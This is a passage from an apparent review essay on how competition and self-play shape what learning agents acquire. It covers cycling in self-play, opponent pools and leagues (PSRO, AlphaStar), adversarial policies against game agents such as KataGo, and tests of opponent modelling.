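Bansal and colleagues describe a penalty taker that moved quickly left and right near the ball "to fool the defender", and a sumo wrestler that tried to fool a charging opponent by stepping aside at the edge of the ring. These descriptions are interpretations of video. The sidestep exploits the opponent's momentum and would work without misleading the opponent. The kicker's movement is a better candidate for functional deception, which is behaviour that misleads another to the actor's benefit, regardless of the actor's mental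 states. To confirm that it was deceptive in this sense, researchers would have to show that the movement made defenders go the wrong way and that kickers scored less often without it.

The skills learned in hide-and-seek also differ from the ones Humphrey had in mind. The opponents created the problems, but the solutions were mostly physical, such as where to put a box or how to get over a wall. A hider could master all of them without estimating what any particular seeker knew or intended. Hide-and-seek is therefore much stronger evidence that rivals drive learning than that they make an agent socially clever.

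### Physical and open-ended environments since 2025

Simulated agents readily exploit flaws in the simulation, so behaviour they learn in competition needs testing on real machines. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of drone-racing policies in simulation, then flew them on real 32-gram drones without further training. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate ahead of its opponent, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with penalties for crashing and for violent turns. The training left out the usual reward for progress towards the next gate, but the drones still learned to fly fast, overtake and block.

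These policies transferred to the real drones more reliably than policies trained alone with the progress reward, although the simulator and the hardware were the same. This is encouraging, but the two training setups differed in their reward as well as in the presence of an opponent. When Pasumarti and colleagues kept the progress reward, added a bonus for overtaking and trained the drones against each other, the results were worse than with their own reward, particularly on tracks with obstacles. Evidently a rival was not enough, and the reward also had to leave the drones free to depart from the shortest line to avoid an obstacle or block an opponent.

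In other recent work, an algorithm again sets some of the problems. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method first published in 2023, in which a "teacher" program selects arenas for a learner that also faces a growing population of opponents. The teacher gives priority to arenas with high regret, where the learner falls furthest short of the score it could have achieved. In a game of laser tag, it initially chose larger mazes. After more capable opponents joined the population, it switched to small grids crowded with walls, where the players meet sooner and more often. The most useful arena therefore depended on how good the opponents were, which complements the finding that hide-and-seek went through fewer stages without walls.

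*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses "autocurriculum" more broadly than Leibo and colleagues, who reserved the word for challenges that learners create for one another. In the 2026 paper, it covers methods that continually propose worthwhile tasks to a learner without aiming at any final task. If an agent improves while a teacher program is choosing its tasks, competition can account for only part of the improvement.

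*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS lab, returns most directly to hide-and-seek. Its players are built on a pretrained foundation model, a large network already trained on vast amounts of data. One hider prepares the scene, and then one seeker takes over. Each sees only computer-generated images from its own viewpoint and acts by writing short Python programs. Instead of updating the network's weights, the players learn through written notes. After every round of five games, players in each role review their failures and add notes to a "playbook", which the players read before the next round.

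Hiders were building shelters with panels by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers were using ramps to climb over walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). In one game, a seeker whose jump fell short moved the ramp closer and tried again. In the 2019 experiment, shelter building took 25 million episodes and ramp use took 100 million. The report warns against treating these figures as a ratio of efficiency, because the 2019 agents began with random networks, while these agents began with a general knowledge of objects and tools. Their training data may also have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment, in which case they did not discover the use of ramps independently.

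The new version is faster than the old one, but it is weaker evidence that competition sets new problems. It covers shelters and ramps but reports no comparable chain of six stages. The same routine of playing and writing notes also produced improvement in tasks without an opponent. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 to 41 seconds in four rounds, and an agent operating a wheel loader alone in a quarry improved its score from 30 to 90.9 out of 100.

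## When self-play goes in circles and when it escalates

The hide-and-seek agents kept giving each other new problems through six stages. This does not guarantee lasting improvement, because a player can beat its latest opponent and still lose to one it would have beaten much earlier in training.

Colonel Blotto, a game often used to model elections, shows how this happens. Two players each divide 10 coins among three areas without seeing the other's choice. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A split of 4-3-3 beats 6-2-2 by taking the second and third areas. But 5-5-0 beats 4-3-3, and 6-2-2 beats 5-5-0. A player who began with 6-2-2 and always switched to whichever of these splits beat the last one would be back at 6-2-2 after three switches.

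This is Red Queen cycling, in which an agent continually adapts to an opponent that repeats old strategies, without lasting improvement. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate cycling from ordinary differences in skill. They give each pair of agents a score, φ(*v*, *w*), which is positive if *v* tends to beat *w*. Because the game is zero-sum, the scores are antisymmetric, meaning φ(*v*, *w*) = −φ(*w*, *v*).

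A game is transitive if every agent has a rating *f* and the score is always the difference between two ratings:

φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*).

A game is cyclic if each agent's wins against some agents exactly offset its losses to others, so that its average score against all agents is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic.

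Averages and subtraction are enough to find the two parts in a small table of results. Suppose an agent's score against an opponent is the share of games it wins minus the share it loses. A beats B by 0.6 (80 wins in 100 games), B beats C by 0.4 (70 wins), and C beats A by 0.2 (60 wins). Each agent's rating is the average of the scores in its row, including the 0 against itself.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
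|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.133 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.067 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.067 |

If ratings alone determined the scores, A would beat both B and C by 0.2, and B and C would draw. Subtracting these predictions from the real scores leaves a pure rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 0.4.

A has the highest rating but loses to C in 60 games out of 100. Its rating also depends on which other agents are in the table. If a second copy of C joins, A and B tie at 0.05, although no agent plays differently. The ratings don't show which agent is most useful either. A player at the Nash equilibrium of this game would choose A a third of the time, B a sixth of the time and C half the time, even though C ties with B for the lowest rating.

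Self-play works well when a game is mostly transitive, because an agent that beats its previous version then beats all the earlier ones too. Playing against a copy of itself also keeps the agent challenged, whereas it soon has little left to learn from a fixed opponent that it far outclasses.

Self-play fails in the three-agent example because an agent that starts as A and always changes to whatever beats its latest version becomes C, then B, then A again. Its winning margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so it appears to improve faster with each change.

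A cycle can also be hard to spot. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. A training run that has shown only improvement could therefore be partway through a very long cycle.

### Forgetting

Self-play goes in circles partly because agents forget. Each training update improves an agent's policy against the opponents it currently faces. If none of them uses a particular attack, defending against it earns no reward, and updates that improve other behaviour can overwrite the defence. The old attack then works again, so training reinforces it in any opponent that happens to try it. The first agent has to relearn the defence, and may forget something else as it does. Both sides keep learning and winning, but neither ends up with more skills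 than before.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train against an accumulated population of agents. They used Blotto and a similar game called differentiable Lotto, in which players position servers to attract customers. The final agent from self-play did worst in both games. When the researchers kept every agent from self-play and judged them as a group, self-play still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto, it slightly outperformed two of the other three methods.

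In Blotto, self-play found useful strategies during training that the final agent lacked. The final agent could not have kept them all, because each of these agents always plays the same split of coins. A network with memory and a larger range of actions could in principle keep several defences at once, but self-play against the latest copy does not reward it for doing so.

### Testing agents against their ancestors

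Researchers can't tell progress from cycling by looking only at results against current opponents. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who studied simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed saving the best individual of every generation and playing it against the best opponents from all earlier generations. They called this "current individual versus ancestral opponents", or CIAO. If strategies are cycling, an individual should beat opponents from some periods and lose to opponents from others. Cliff and Miller found that their pursuers and evaders became good at their tasks but specialised in countering their opponents' current strategies.

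In 1998, Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, used an extended version that they called the Master Tournament, in which the best individual of each generation plays the best opponents of every generation, including later ones. They applied it to simulations of the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, in a square arena with 47-centimetre sides. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but had only infrared sensors, which reached 3 or 4 centimetres and left blind spots behind it on both sides.

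Small neural networks controlled the robots. A population of 100 predators and a population of 100 prey evolved for 100 generations, and each individual competed against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds; otherwise the prey scored 1.

Averaged over ten runs, Master Tournament performance did not rise at all. The populations were cycling through the following strategies:

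| Strategy | What it defeats |
|---|---|
| Predator chases | Prey that stays still near a wall |
| Prey keeps moving fast | Predator that chases |
| Predator waits for the prey to come close | Prey that keeps moving fast |
| Prey stays still near a wall | Predator that waits |

In the best run, the prey began moving fast in generation 21, stopped after 15 generations, and returned to moving fast in generations 58 and 98. The predators began waiting in generation 10, stopped 28 generations later, and started again in generation 57.

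Nolfi and Floreano found two ways to reduce the cycling. One was to draw opponents at random from all previous generations, an early form of the opponent pool. The populations evolved the same kinds of strategies as before, but now refined them instead of dropping them, and their tournament performance rose steadily.

The other was to give the prey a camera with a 240-degree view. Both populations then improved, even though they faced only recent opponents. Nolfi and Floreano had predicted this, because prey that could barely see could refine a strategy only up to a point, and then could respond to a better predator only by switching to another strategy. For the Machiavellian hypothesis, this suggests that competition keeps raising skill only when the competitors already have enough perception and control to refine their strategies.

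When Nolfi and Floreano combined the two changes, performance in the tournament rose further. Yet in direct matches, robots that had evolved against opponents from all generations tended to lose to robots that had evolved against recent ones. Results varied widely between runs, but they show that a robot can do well against its own ancestors and still do poorly against other opponents.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) therefore distinguish local progress (against current competitors), historical progress (against old ones) and global progress (against new ones). They report achieving long-term global progress, but say that earlier experiments in competitive coevolution had produced no evidence of it and had mostly ended in cycles. CIAO can detect only historical progress, so an experiment on the ratchet should also include opponents from outside the training run.

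Nolfi and Floreano also argue that, in some circumstances, individuals do better with a simple strategy that is easy to change than with a complex one that works against many opponents. Competition would then favour lineages that switch quickly between simple strategies over the adaptable individuals that Humphrey's ratchet requires. Sims suspected something similar of his simulated creatures.

### The spinning top

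Cycling matters more in some games than in others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy playing share the shape of a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and the width at each height represents how much strategies of about that strength cycle. The shape is narrow at the top because few styles of play hold up against experts, and wide in the middle because average players can have many different styles that counter one another. It is narrow again at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone.

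Their argument for a wide middle relies on strategies that identify themselves through their opening moves. Suppose each player can send *n* bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. A strategy could then encode an identity number in its moves, read its opponent's number, look up in a shared list which of them should win, and play accordingly. There are about 2^*n* such strategies, and the list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all of them. In Go, each player can encode a message by placing stones on its own half of the board. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that this allows at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

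Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody trying to win would play like this. The proof shows that vast cycles exist somewhere in the game, but not that they become rarer as players improve. The evidence that they do comes from experiments.

They examined nine games. For most of them, they sampled about 1,000 agents, using search programs of varying strength and some that tried to lose, and recorded the result of every pairing. They then sorted the agents into Nash clusters by calculating the Nash equilibrium of the whole table, putting every agent included in the equilibrium into the top cluster, and repeating the process with the remaining agents. A, B and C in the earlier example would form one cluster of three. Larger clusters indicate more cycling.

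In games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, the clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller towards both ends. In Blotto, however, the clusters kept growing as strength increased, because a stronger player has to mix more and more ways of dividing the coins.

Records of human play give similar results. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports a spinning-top structure in games from the online chess servers Lichess and FICS, with Nash clusters never much larger than 50. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most three-way cycles among strategies with average win rates between 0.4 and 0.6.

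The counts of three-way cycles are weaker evidence than they look. For a strategy to be part of such a cycle, it must beat one of the other two strategies and lose to the other. With 1,000 opponents, a strategy that beats half of them can belong to at most 500 × 500 = 250,000 cycles, while one that beats 950, or only 50, can belong to at most 950 × 50 = 47,500. The counts are therefore likely to fall somewhat for the strongest and weakest strategies in almost any game. Nash clusters are better evidence because they can produce a different shape, as the Blotto result shows.

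### Does two-player competition run out of novelty?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that as skill rises in a two-player zero-sum game, the possible policies narrow to a small set that beat one another in cycles, so the agents stop having new experiences. They think innovation can keep building on itself only when there are more than two players or when the players' interests are not completely opposed.

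Go and chess suggest that this inference is premature. The width of the spinning top at a given height represents how many styles counter one another at that level of skill, not how many levels are above it. A player climbing a tall, narrow top would meet few cycles but would keep meeting stronger opponents, and would need new ideas to beat them. Go players have been improving for millennia, yet AlphaGo Zero still dropped some of their standard sequences. Self-play has also made chess programs much stronger than the human players whose games show the narrowing.

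Improvement must still end, because these games are finite. A player who has mastered tic-tac-toe, for example, has nothing more to learn from it. The hide-and-seek agents stopped producing new strategies. So Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are probably right that novelty runs out, but the spinning-top model doesn't show how soon.

There is little evidence here about how narrow the range of strategies is at the top level of Go. The Go agents that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled played on a 3 by 3 board, and even there the strongest agents needed more than one style. Human chess records are also limited, because they include no play stronger than the best humans'. Neither source justifies concluding that experts in the full-sized games have almost run out of things to discover.

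### Language models and Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied cycling and escalation in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Small programs called warriors run in the same memory, and the last one running wins. The memory holds both instructions and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code or its own. Some warriors scatter instructions that crash any program that executes them. Others copy themselves widely or search for their opponent before attacking. The programming language can express any computation, so the game could in principle support a very long arms race.

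Kumar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. The model did not learn during the experiment. In each round, a search algorithm tested the modified warriors and kept the best one of each behavioural type, defined by how many processes it started and how much memory it used. The search did significantly worse when all the warriors competed for a single place instead. At the end of each round, the champion joined the opponents for the next round. In the full version of the method, each new warrior fought all the previous champions at once.

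The first experiment ran a single round of search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting specialists defeated or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, but an average specialist managed only 27.9 per cent. Most had apparently learned to beat one opponent and little else. The average specialist still did far better than warriors the model wrote without any search, which defeated 1.7 per cent on average.

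Kumar and colleagues then ran the method for many rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-designed warriors. This tests global progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense, because the opponents came from outside the evolving lineage. On average, champions from later rounds defeated or tied with a larger share of the human-designed warriors. One warrior, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, defeated 80 per cent of them.

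Cycles also became less common when the warriors faced more of their predecessors. Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three champions in which each beat one of the others. Across all the runs, there were 77 per cent fewer such groups when warriors trained against the champions of up to ten previous rounds instead of only the latest one.

More surprisingly, performance against human warriors rose even when each new warrior fought only the latest champion. Nolfi and Floreano's robots had faced opponents from ten generations and, without the extra camera, made no overall progress. One likely reason is that the language model started every Core War round with all the earlier champions available to modify, so a strategy could survive even when it wasn't useful against current opponents. Later warriors also came from more rounds of search, which may explain some of the improvement. An equally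 long search against a fixed opponent would help separate the effect of extra search from that of changing opponents.

Warriors from different runs also increasingly did well and badly against the same human opponents, although their source code remained as varied as before. This is roughly what would happen if there were fewer ways to succeed as skill rises. But the effect was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. If the fitted trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence that novelty was about to run out.

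Change also slowed within each run, partly because of the design. As the list of former champions grows, each new one changes the task less. Nolfi and Floreano had the same worry about drawing opponents from all previous generations, since the pressure to adapt to the current opponent fades as older ones accumulate. Keeping many past opponents can prevent cycling but still weaken the competition that was supposed to drive progress.

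In these experiments, the researchers stored old opponents to serve as the memory. Leibo and colleagues propose that culture does this for humans. They think autocurricula occur throughout animal evolution, but only humans have a cultural memory long enough to escape the cycles and build one innovation on another. This would explain why other apes did not follow the same path, but it makes social competition a less complete explanation of intelligence. Humphrey's ratchet was supposed to work on apes as well as people, so either genes and individual memory preserve enough old solutions for apes to build on, or much of their competition went in cycles.

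## How the number and variety of opponents affect what is learned

Training against stored opponents can keep a learner from cycling through the same strategies, but researchers still have to decide how many opponents to keep, how different they should be, and how often the learner should meet each one. These choices matter for the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis because biologists often test it by checking whether animals from larger groups are cleverer.

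### Sampling past selves

An opponent pool is the set of agents that a learner may meet during training. In the simplest version, the training program regularly saves a copy of the learner's policy and draws one of these copies as the opponent at the start of each episode. The copy stays fixed while the learner trains against it. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses this method because an opponent that changed with every update would give the learner a moving target. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours recent copies.

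Bansal and colleagues tested how far back in training to go when selecting opponents. They trained four versions of each sumo wrestler, each with a different range of past opponents, then played the four against one another at various points in training. The table shows the average share of games each version won, and some games were tied.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Four-legged |
|---|---|---|
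| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the opponent's latest version gave the worst results for both the humanoid and the four-legged bodies. The humanoids did best when their opponents came from a moderately long history of past versions, perhaps because the earliest versions fell over within a few steps and were useless as opponents. The four-legged bodies did best with the whole history, which may be because a four-legged body is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring when it moves at random.

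Training against earlier versions of oneself doesn't always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in this card game, agents trained with PPO against saved copies of themselves did 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points worse on three tests than agents trained against their current selves. With a second learning algorithm, agents trained against saved copies did worse even than those trained against a single scripted opponent. The paper's explanation is that games against old opponents used up a limited training budget, and it leaves open whether the variety would help in longer training.

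### Adding a best response to the pool

A pool of past selves contains whatever training happened to produce. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more deliberate method called Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). It repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and record the average results in a table.
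2. Use the table to calculate a mixture, meaning a probability of meeting each policy. The Nash equilibrium of the table is one choice.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from this mixture, so that it becomes roughly a best response.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

Self-play would cycle forever through the three agents from the earlier example, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but PSRO would not. If PSRO starts with A alone, the best response is C. The equilibrium of a pool containing A and C is to play C every time, and the best response to that is B. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is a mixture that none of them beats, so the process stops.

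Several older methods differ from this method only in the second step. Putting all the probability on the newest policy gives iterated best response, which cycles. Giving every past policy the same probability gives fictitious play. If it uses the Nash equilibrium and exact best responses, this method is certain to reach an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game, though it may have to add every strategy first, as it did here. Reinforcement learning, however, finds only approximate best responses. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every policy in the pool a minimum probability, because an agent that meets only equilibrium opponents may not learn to handle others.

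Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents depended on the partners they had trained with. In a game of laser tag, two agents moved around a grid and earned a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and paired agents from separate runs. Agents that had learned alongside only one partner had a combined score of 30.44 with that partner but 20.03 with an agent from another run, a loss of 34 per cent. On a larger map, where each agent saw less of the arena, the loss was 72 per cent.

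A faster version of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, cut these losses to 5.5 and 15 per cent, though the agents scored slightly lower with familiar partners. In a game of collecting apples, agents lost almost nothing with strangers even without PSRO, presumably because their success depended little on what the other agents did.

In a test on Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, which agents were more capable depended on the measure. Agents trained with a form of fictitious play eventually became harder to exploit than the PSRO agents, meaning that an opponent using the best possible counter-strategy would gain less against them. The PSRO agents won more against a set of fixed opponents, probably because they had learned to recognise and punish particular weaknesses.

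### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build economies and armies at the same time, and each player sees only the enemy units within sight of their own. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called AlphaStar in a league of opponents with different roles.

The main agents, which the researchers wanted to become strong, play current main agents and saved players from the whole league. The main exploiters play only the current main agents, so they learn whatever beats those agents, even if it would fail against anyone else. The league exploiters play all the saved players, which rewards them for finding weaknesses that the whole league shares. The training program periodically resets exploiters to their starting network, which encourages them to find a different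 attack.

The main agents choose saved opponents by prioritised matching, which makes an opponent more likely to be chosen the more often it beats the agent. For example, if three saved opponents beat a main agent in 60, 30 and 10 per cent of games, the agent would play the first six times as often as the third. Each main agent therefore spends little time on opponents it already beats.

The league had twelve learning agents and produced almost 900 saved players in 44 days. On the game's public server, the final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players.

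Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments, on one map and with one of the game's three races, to find out which parts of this design mattered. In the first experiments, which had no exploiters, they varied how a main agent was matched with its opponents.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions with prioritised matching | 1,273 | 70% |
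| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half prioritised, half current self | 1,540 | 71% |

A larger lead in Elo rating means a higher expected win rate. Most of the agent's rating evidently came from self-play. Past opponents added only 21 points, but they stopped the agent from losing to its earlier versions. This fits the Big 2 result, where training against old copies instead of the current self weakened the agent.

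Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 284 points would mean that the final agent wins about 84 per cent of games against the original. With the same two additions, a separate measure of the whole league's resistance to exploitation rose from 6 to 35 and then to 62 per cent.

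These effects are large, but each addition increased both the number of learning agents and the variety of roles. Adding the same number of ordinary main agents instead would have helped separate the effect of number from that of variety. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses when they trained towards specified goals, which suggests that opponents' goals matter as well as their number.

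### Populations that copy and populations that grow

In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag. Two teams of two tried to take each other's flag on maps that changed from game to game. The training program drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from the 30 agents, so every agent had to cooperate with some of the agents it competed against in other games.

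Each agent also had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. When an agent fell well behind another, it copied the stronger agent's network and internal rewards, with small random changes to the rewards and learning settings. The population therefore evolved while its members learned. The final agents won more often than strong human players. Copying makes a population more alike, however, so the 30 agents may have provided far fewer than 30 different opponents.

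In Malthusian reinforcement learning, which Leibo and colleagues describe as an extension of self-play, the number of players in an episode can change. The agents belong to subpopulations, and a subpopulation grows in proportion to its success. If one foraging policy is good at collecting the nearest food, agents with that policy become more numerous, the nearest food runs out sooner, and each agent collects less. A previously worse policy, such as travelling to food that nobody else is using, can then become the better choice.

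Success thus creates competitive pressure, which can push agents out of mediocre solutions where agents learning alone remain stuck. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that while crowding leads agents to search for unused resources, it often leaves them unable to reach solutions that require cooperation. This is a serious limitation for the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which includes alliances and reconciliation.

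### Separating number from variety

Leibo and colleagues observe that successful self-play methods usually train against as large and diverse a set of old policies as possible. Size and diversity are easy to confuse, because a larger pool usually contains more kinds of opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a measure that distinguishes them. They call it effective diversity:

*d* = Σ *p*(*i*) *p*(*j*) max(φ(*i*, *j*), 0).

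Here *p*(*i*) is the probability of agent *i* in the pool's Nash equilibrium, φ(*i*, *j*) is its score against agent *j*, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of agents. Because of the maximum with zero, the sum counts each winning margin once and ignores the corresponding loss.

In the three-agent example, A, B and C have equilibrium probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Combining these with their winning margins gives

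*d* = (1/3 × 1/6 × 0.6) + (1/6 × 1/2 × 0.4) + (1/2 × 1/3 × 0.2) = 0.1.

If a hundred more copies of C join the pool, *d* stays at 0.1, because the copies share C's half of the probability and draw with one another. Adding an agent that loses to everyone also leaves *d* unchanged, since that agent has no probability in the equilibrium. The measure is high when a pool's best members beat one another in different ways, and an agent doesn't raise it just by being unusual. It doesn't measure skill, though. If a new agent beat all three, the equilibrium would consist of that agent alone and *d* would fall to zero.

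Results from Bansal and colleagues fit the idea that adding near-copies of an opponent helps little. They trained three wrestlers that could face one another and one another's past versions, then compared the best of them with the best of three wrestlers trained separately. Shared training helped the humanoids considerably but made little difference to the four-legged bodies. They suspect that separately trained four-legged wrestlers behave too much alike for a pool of them to offer anything new, but they did not measure variety.

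Lanctot and colleagues varied the number of policy levels on the larger laser-tag map. When paired with agents they had not trained with, agents with three levels lost 24.6 per cent of their reward, those with five lost 15.6 per cent, and those with ten lost 15.0 per cent. The policies were not simple copies, because each new level trained against a mixture that included earlier ones. Even so, going from five levels to ten reduced the loss very little in this small game.

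### Opponents for language models

Recent work on language models has mostly varied the type of opponent. *MAGE* (2026) trained language-model agents to play tic-tac-toe against either one fixed opponent or several kinds. Agents trained against the fixed opponent did slightly better against one version of Monte Carlo tree search, a program that chooses moves by simulating how games might continue. Against a stronger version, agents trained against varied opponents reached a 100 per cent success rate sooner. Among the varied mixtures, training half the time against tree search and half against random or patterned players led to a 67.2 per cent success rate, compared with 57.8 per cent when the mixture leaned towards patterned players. Tic-tac-toe is so simple that these results may be a poor guide to more complex games.

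*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) varied the strength of its agent's opponents. The agent won 56.6 per cent of games against random play, about half against itself, and from 35.2 down to 5.4 per cent against tree search as the search got stronger. It improved most when it trained against itself. When one side was much stronger, it kept winning in the same few ways, so the games offered a narrower range of actions to learn from. A varied pool of opponents can therefore waste training time if most of them are too weak or too strong.

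In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained whole pools of different language models. Two models answer the same instruction, the rest score both answers, and the models learn from the result. A model can improve by learning from an answer that beat its own, so the game is not zero-sum. Training matches models with very different reputations at first and similar ones later, and it favours instructions that still separate good answers from bad.

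Their method improved on an earlier one, which drew instructions at random, in all three pools:

| Pool | Number of models | Improvement in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised models | 9 | 7.4% |
| Models from academic projects | 8 | 2.1% |
| General-purpose models | 4 | 5.2% |

Hahn and colleagues attribute the small gain in the academic pool to its variety, which made it hard to find instructions that helped every model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety or number, because the pools contained different models. A larger pool also has more judges (seven per duel with nine models, two with four), so a benefit from size could come from better judging instead of more varied competition.

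### Opponents from outside the pool

AlphaStar's human opponents did not know whom they were playing, so, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, those games could not show how easily someone might exploit the agent by facing it repeatedly. Other researchers have tested exploitability directly by training an opponent, called an adversarial policy, against one fixed agent until the opponent finds a weakness.

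In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained attackers to beat the simulated bodies that Bansal and colleagues had trained against many past opponents. The attackers trained for less than 3 per cent as many time steps as their victims. In the game where one humanoid has to stop another from running past, the attacker usually won by lying on the ground and moving its limbs in ways that made the runner fall over. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the attacker's position from it, so the attack worked through what the runner saw, not through physical contact. Retraining a victim against an attacker protected it from that attacker, but the researchers could then train a new one that beat it.

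The same weakness exists in programs that play far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play and running at superhuman settings. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late. A human expert learned the method and beat the program without a computer's help.

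The attacker is otherwise a poor player, so the results form a cycle in which amateurs can beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Self-play had made KataGo much stronger without exposing it to this cycle, because strong players had no reason to try a strategy like the attacker's.

Defending the programs has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Repeated attack and retraining resembles training against main exploiters in AlphaStar's league, so the Go result suggests that exploiters help remove particular weaknesses without giving an agent a general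 defence.

These attackers had an advantage that a primate's rival lacks, because KataGo could not learn from its defeats while they practised against it. The results show that a strong program can improve against every opponent it normally meets and still lose to a much weaker one.

### Pool size and group size

The evidence so far supports varied competition more than large numbers of opponents. Even in AlphaStar's league, much of the variety came from people. Every agent began by imitating human games, and later training rewarded some agents for following human strategies. In the shorter experiments, an agent trained with all the human data reached a rating of 1,540, while one trained with none reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. A longer run might have narrowed the gap, but in these experiments agents did not discover the strategies through competition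 alone.

A pool of opponents also differs from a social group. AlphaStar's league contained almost 900 players, but each game had only two. A primate in a group of 50 lives with the other 49 at once, and the friendships and quarrels within the group's 1,225 possible pairs may affect it. Adding saved opponents to a two-player game gives an agent more strategies to counter but doesn't create these relationships. Malthusian learning is closer to group life because it changes how many agents share an episode, but a larger group doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to remember who helped or cheated it.

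A closer test of the hypothesis would keep total training fixed and vary the number of agents in each episode. Some groups would keep the same recognisable members across episodes, and others would consist of strangers. If larger groups produced more capable agents only when members could recognise one another, that would suggest that social relationships contributed to the improvement, not just a wider range of opponents.

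## Whether competing agents come to model one another

An agent benefits from recognising a rival only if it has learned something about that rival. An agent can also win games through a fixed habit, so researchers need evidence other than victories to show that it models its opponents.

### What a winning agent might know

Suppose an agent competes with a stronger rival for food in one of two boxes, and gets it only if the rival opens the empty box. The food is on the right, the rival goes left, and the agent goes right and wins.

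An agent competing with a rival for food hidden in one of two boxes could go to the right-hand box for different reasons. It may have a fixed policy of always going right, which worked in training because most rivals went left. It may estimate how this particular rival behaves, and go right because that rival has usually gone left. Or it may estimate what the rival believes, and go right because the rival saw the food go into the left-hand box but did not see the experimenter move it.

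An experimenter can detect a fixed policy by freezing the agent's network and bringing in a new rival that prefers the right-hand box. An agent with a fixed policy keeps going right and losing, whereas one that estimates its rival's behaviour changes its choice after a few rounds.

An experimenter can test whether the agent also estimates its rival's beliefs by changing what the rival has seen while keeping its behaviour the same. In one trial the rival watches the food move, and in another a screen blocks its view, but it makes the same movements in both until it chooses. The agent's predictions will differ between the trials if it estimates beliefs, but not if it uses only past behaviour.

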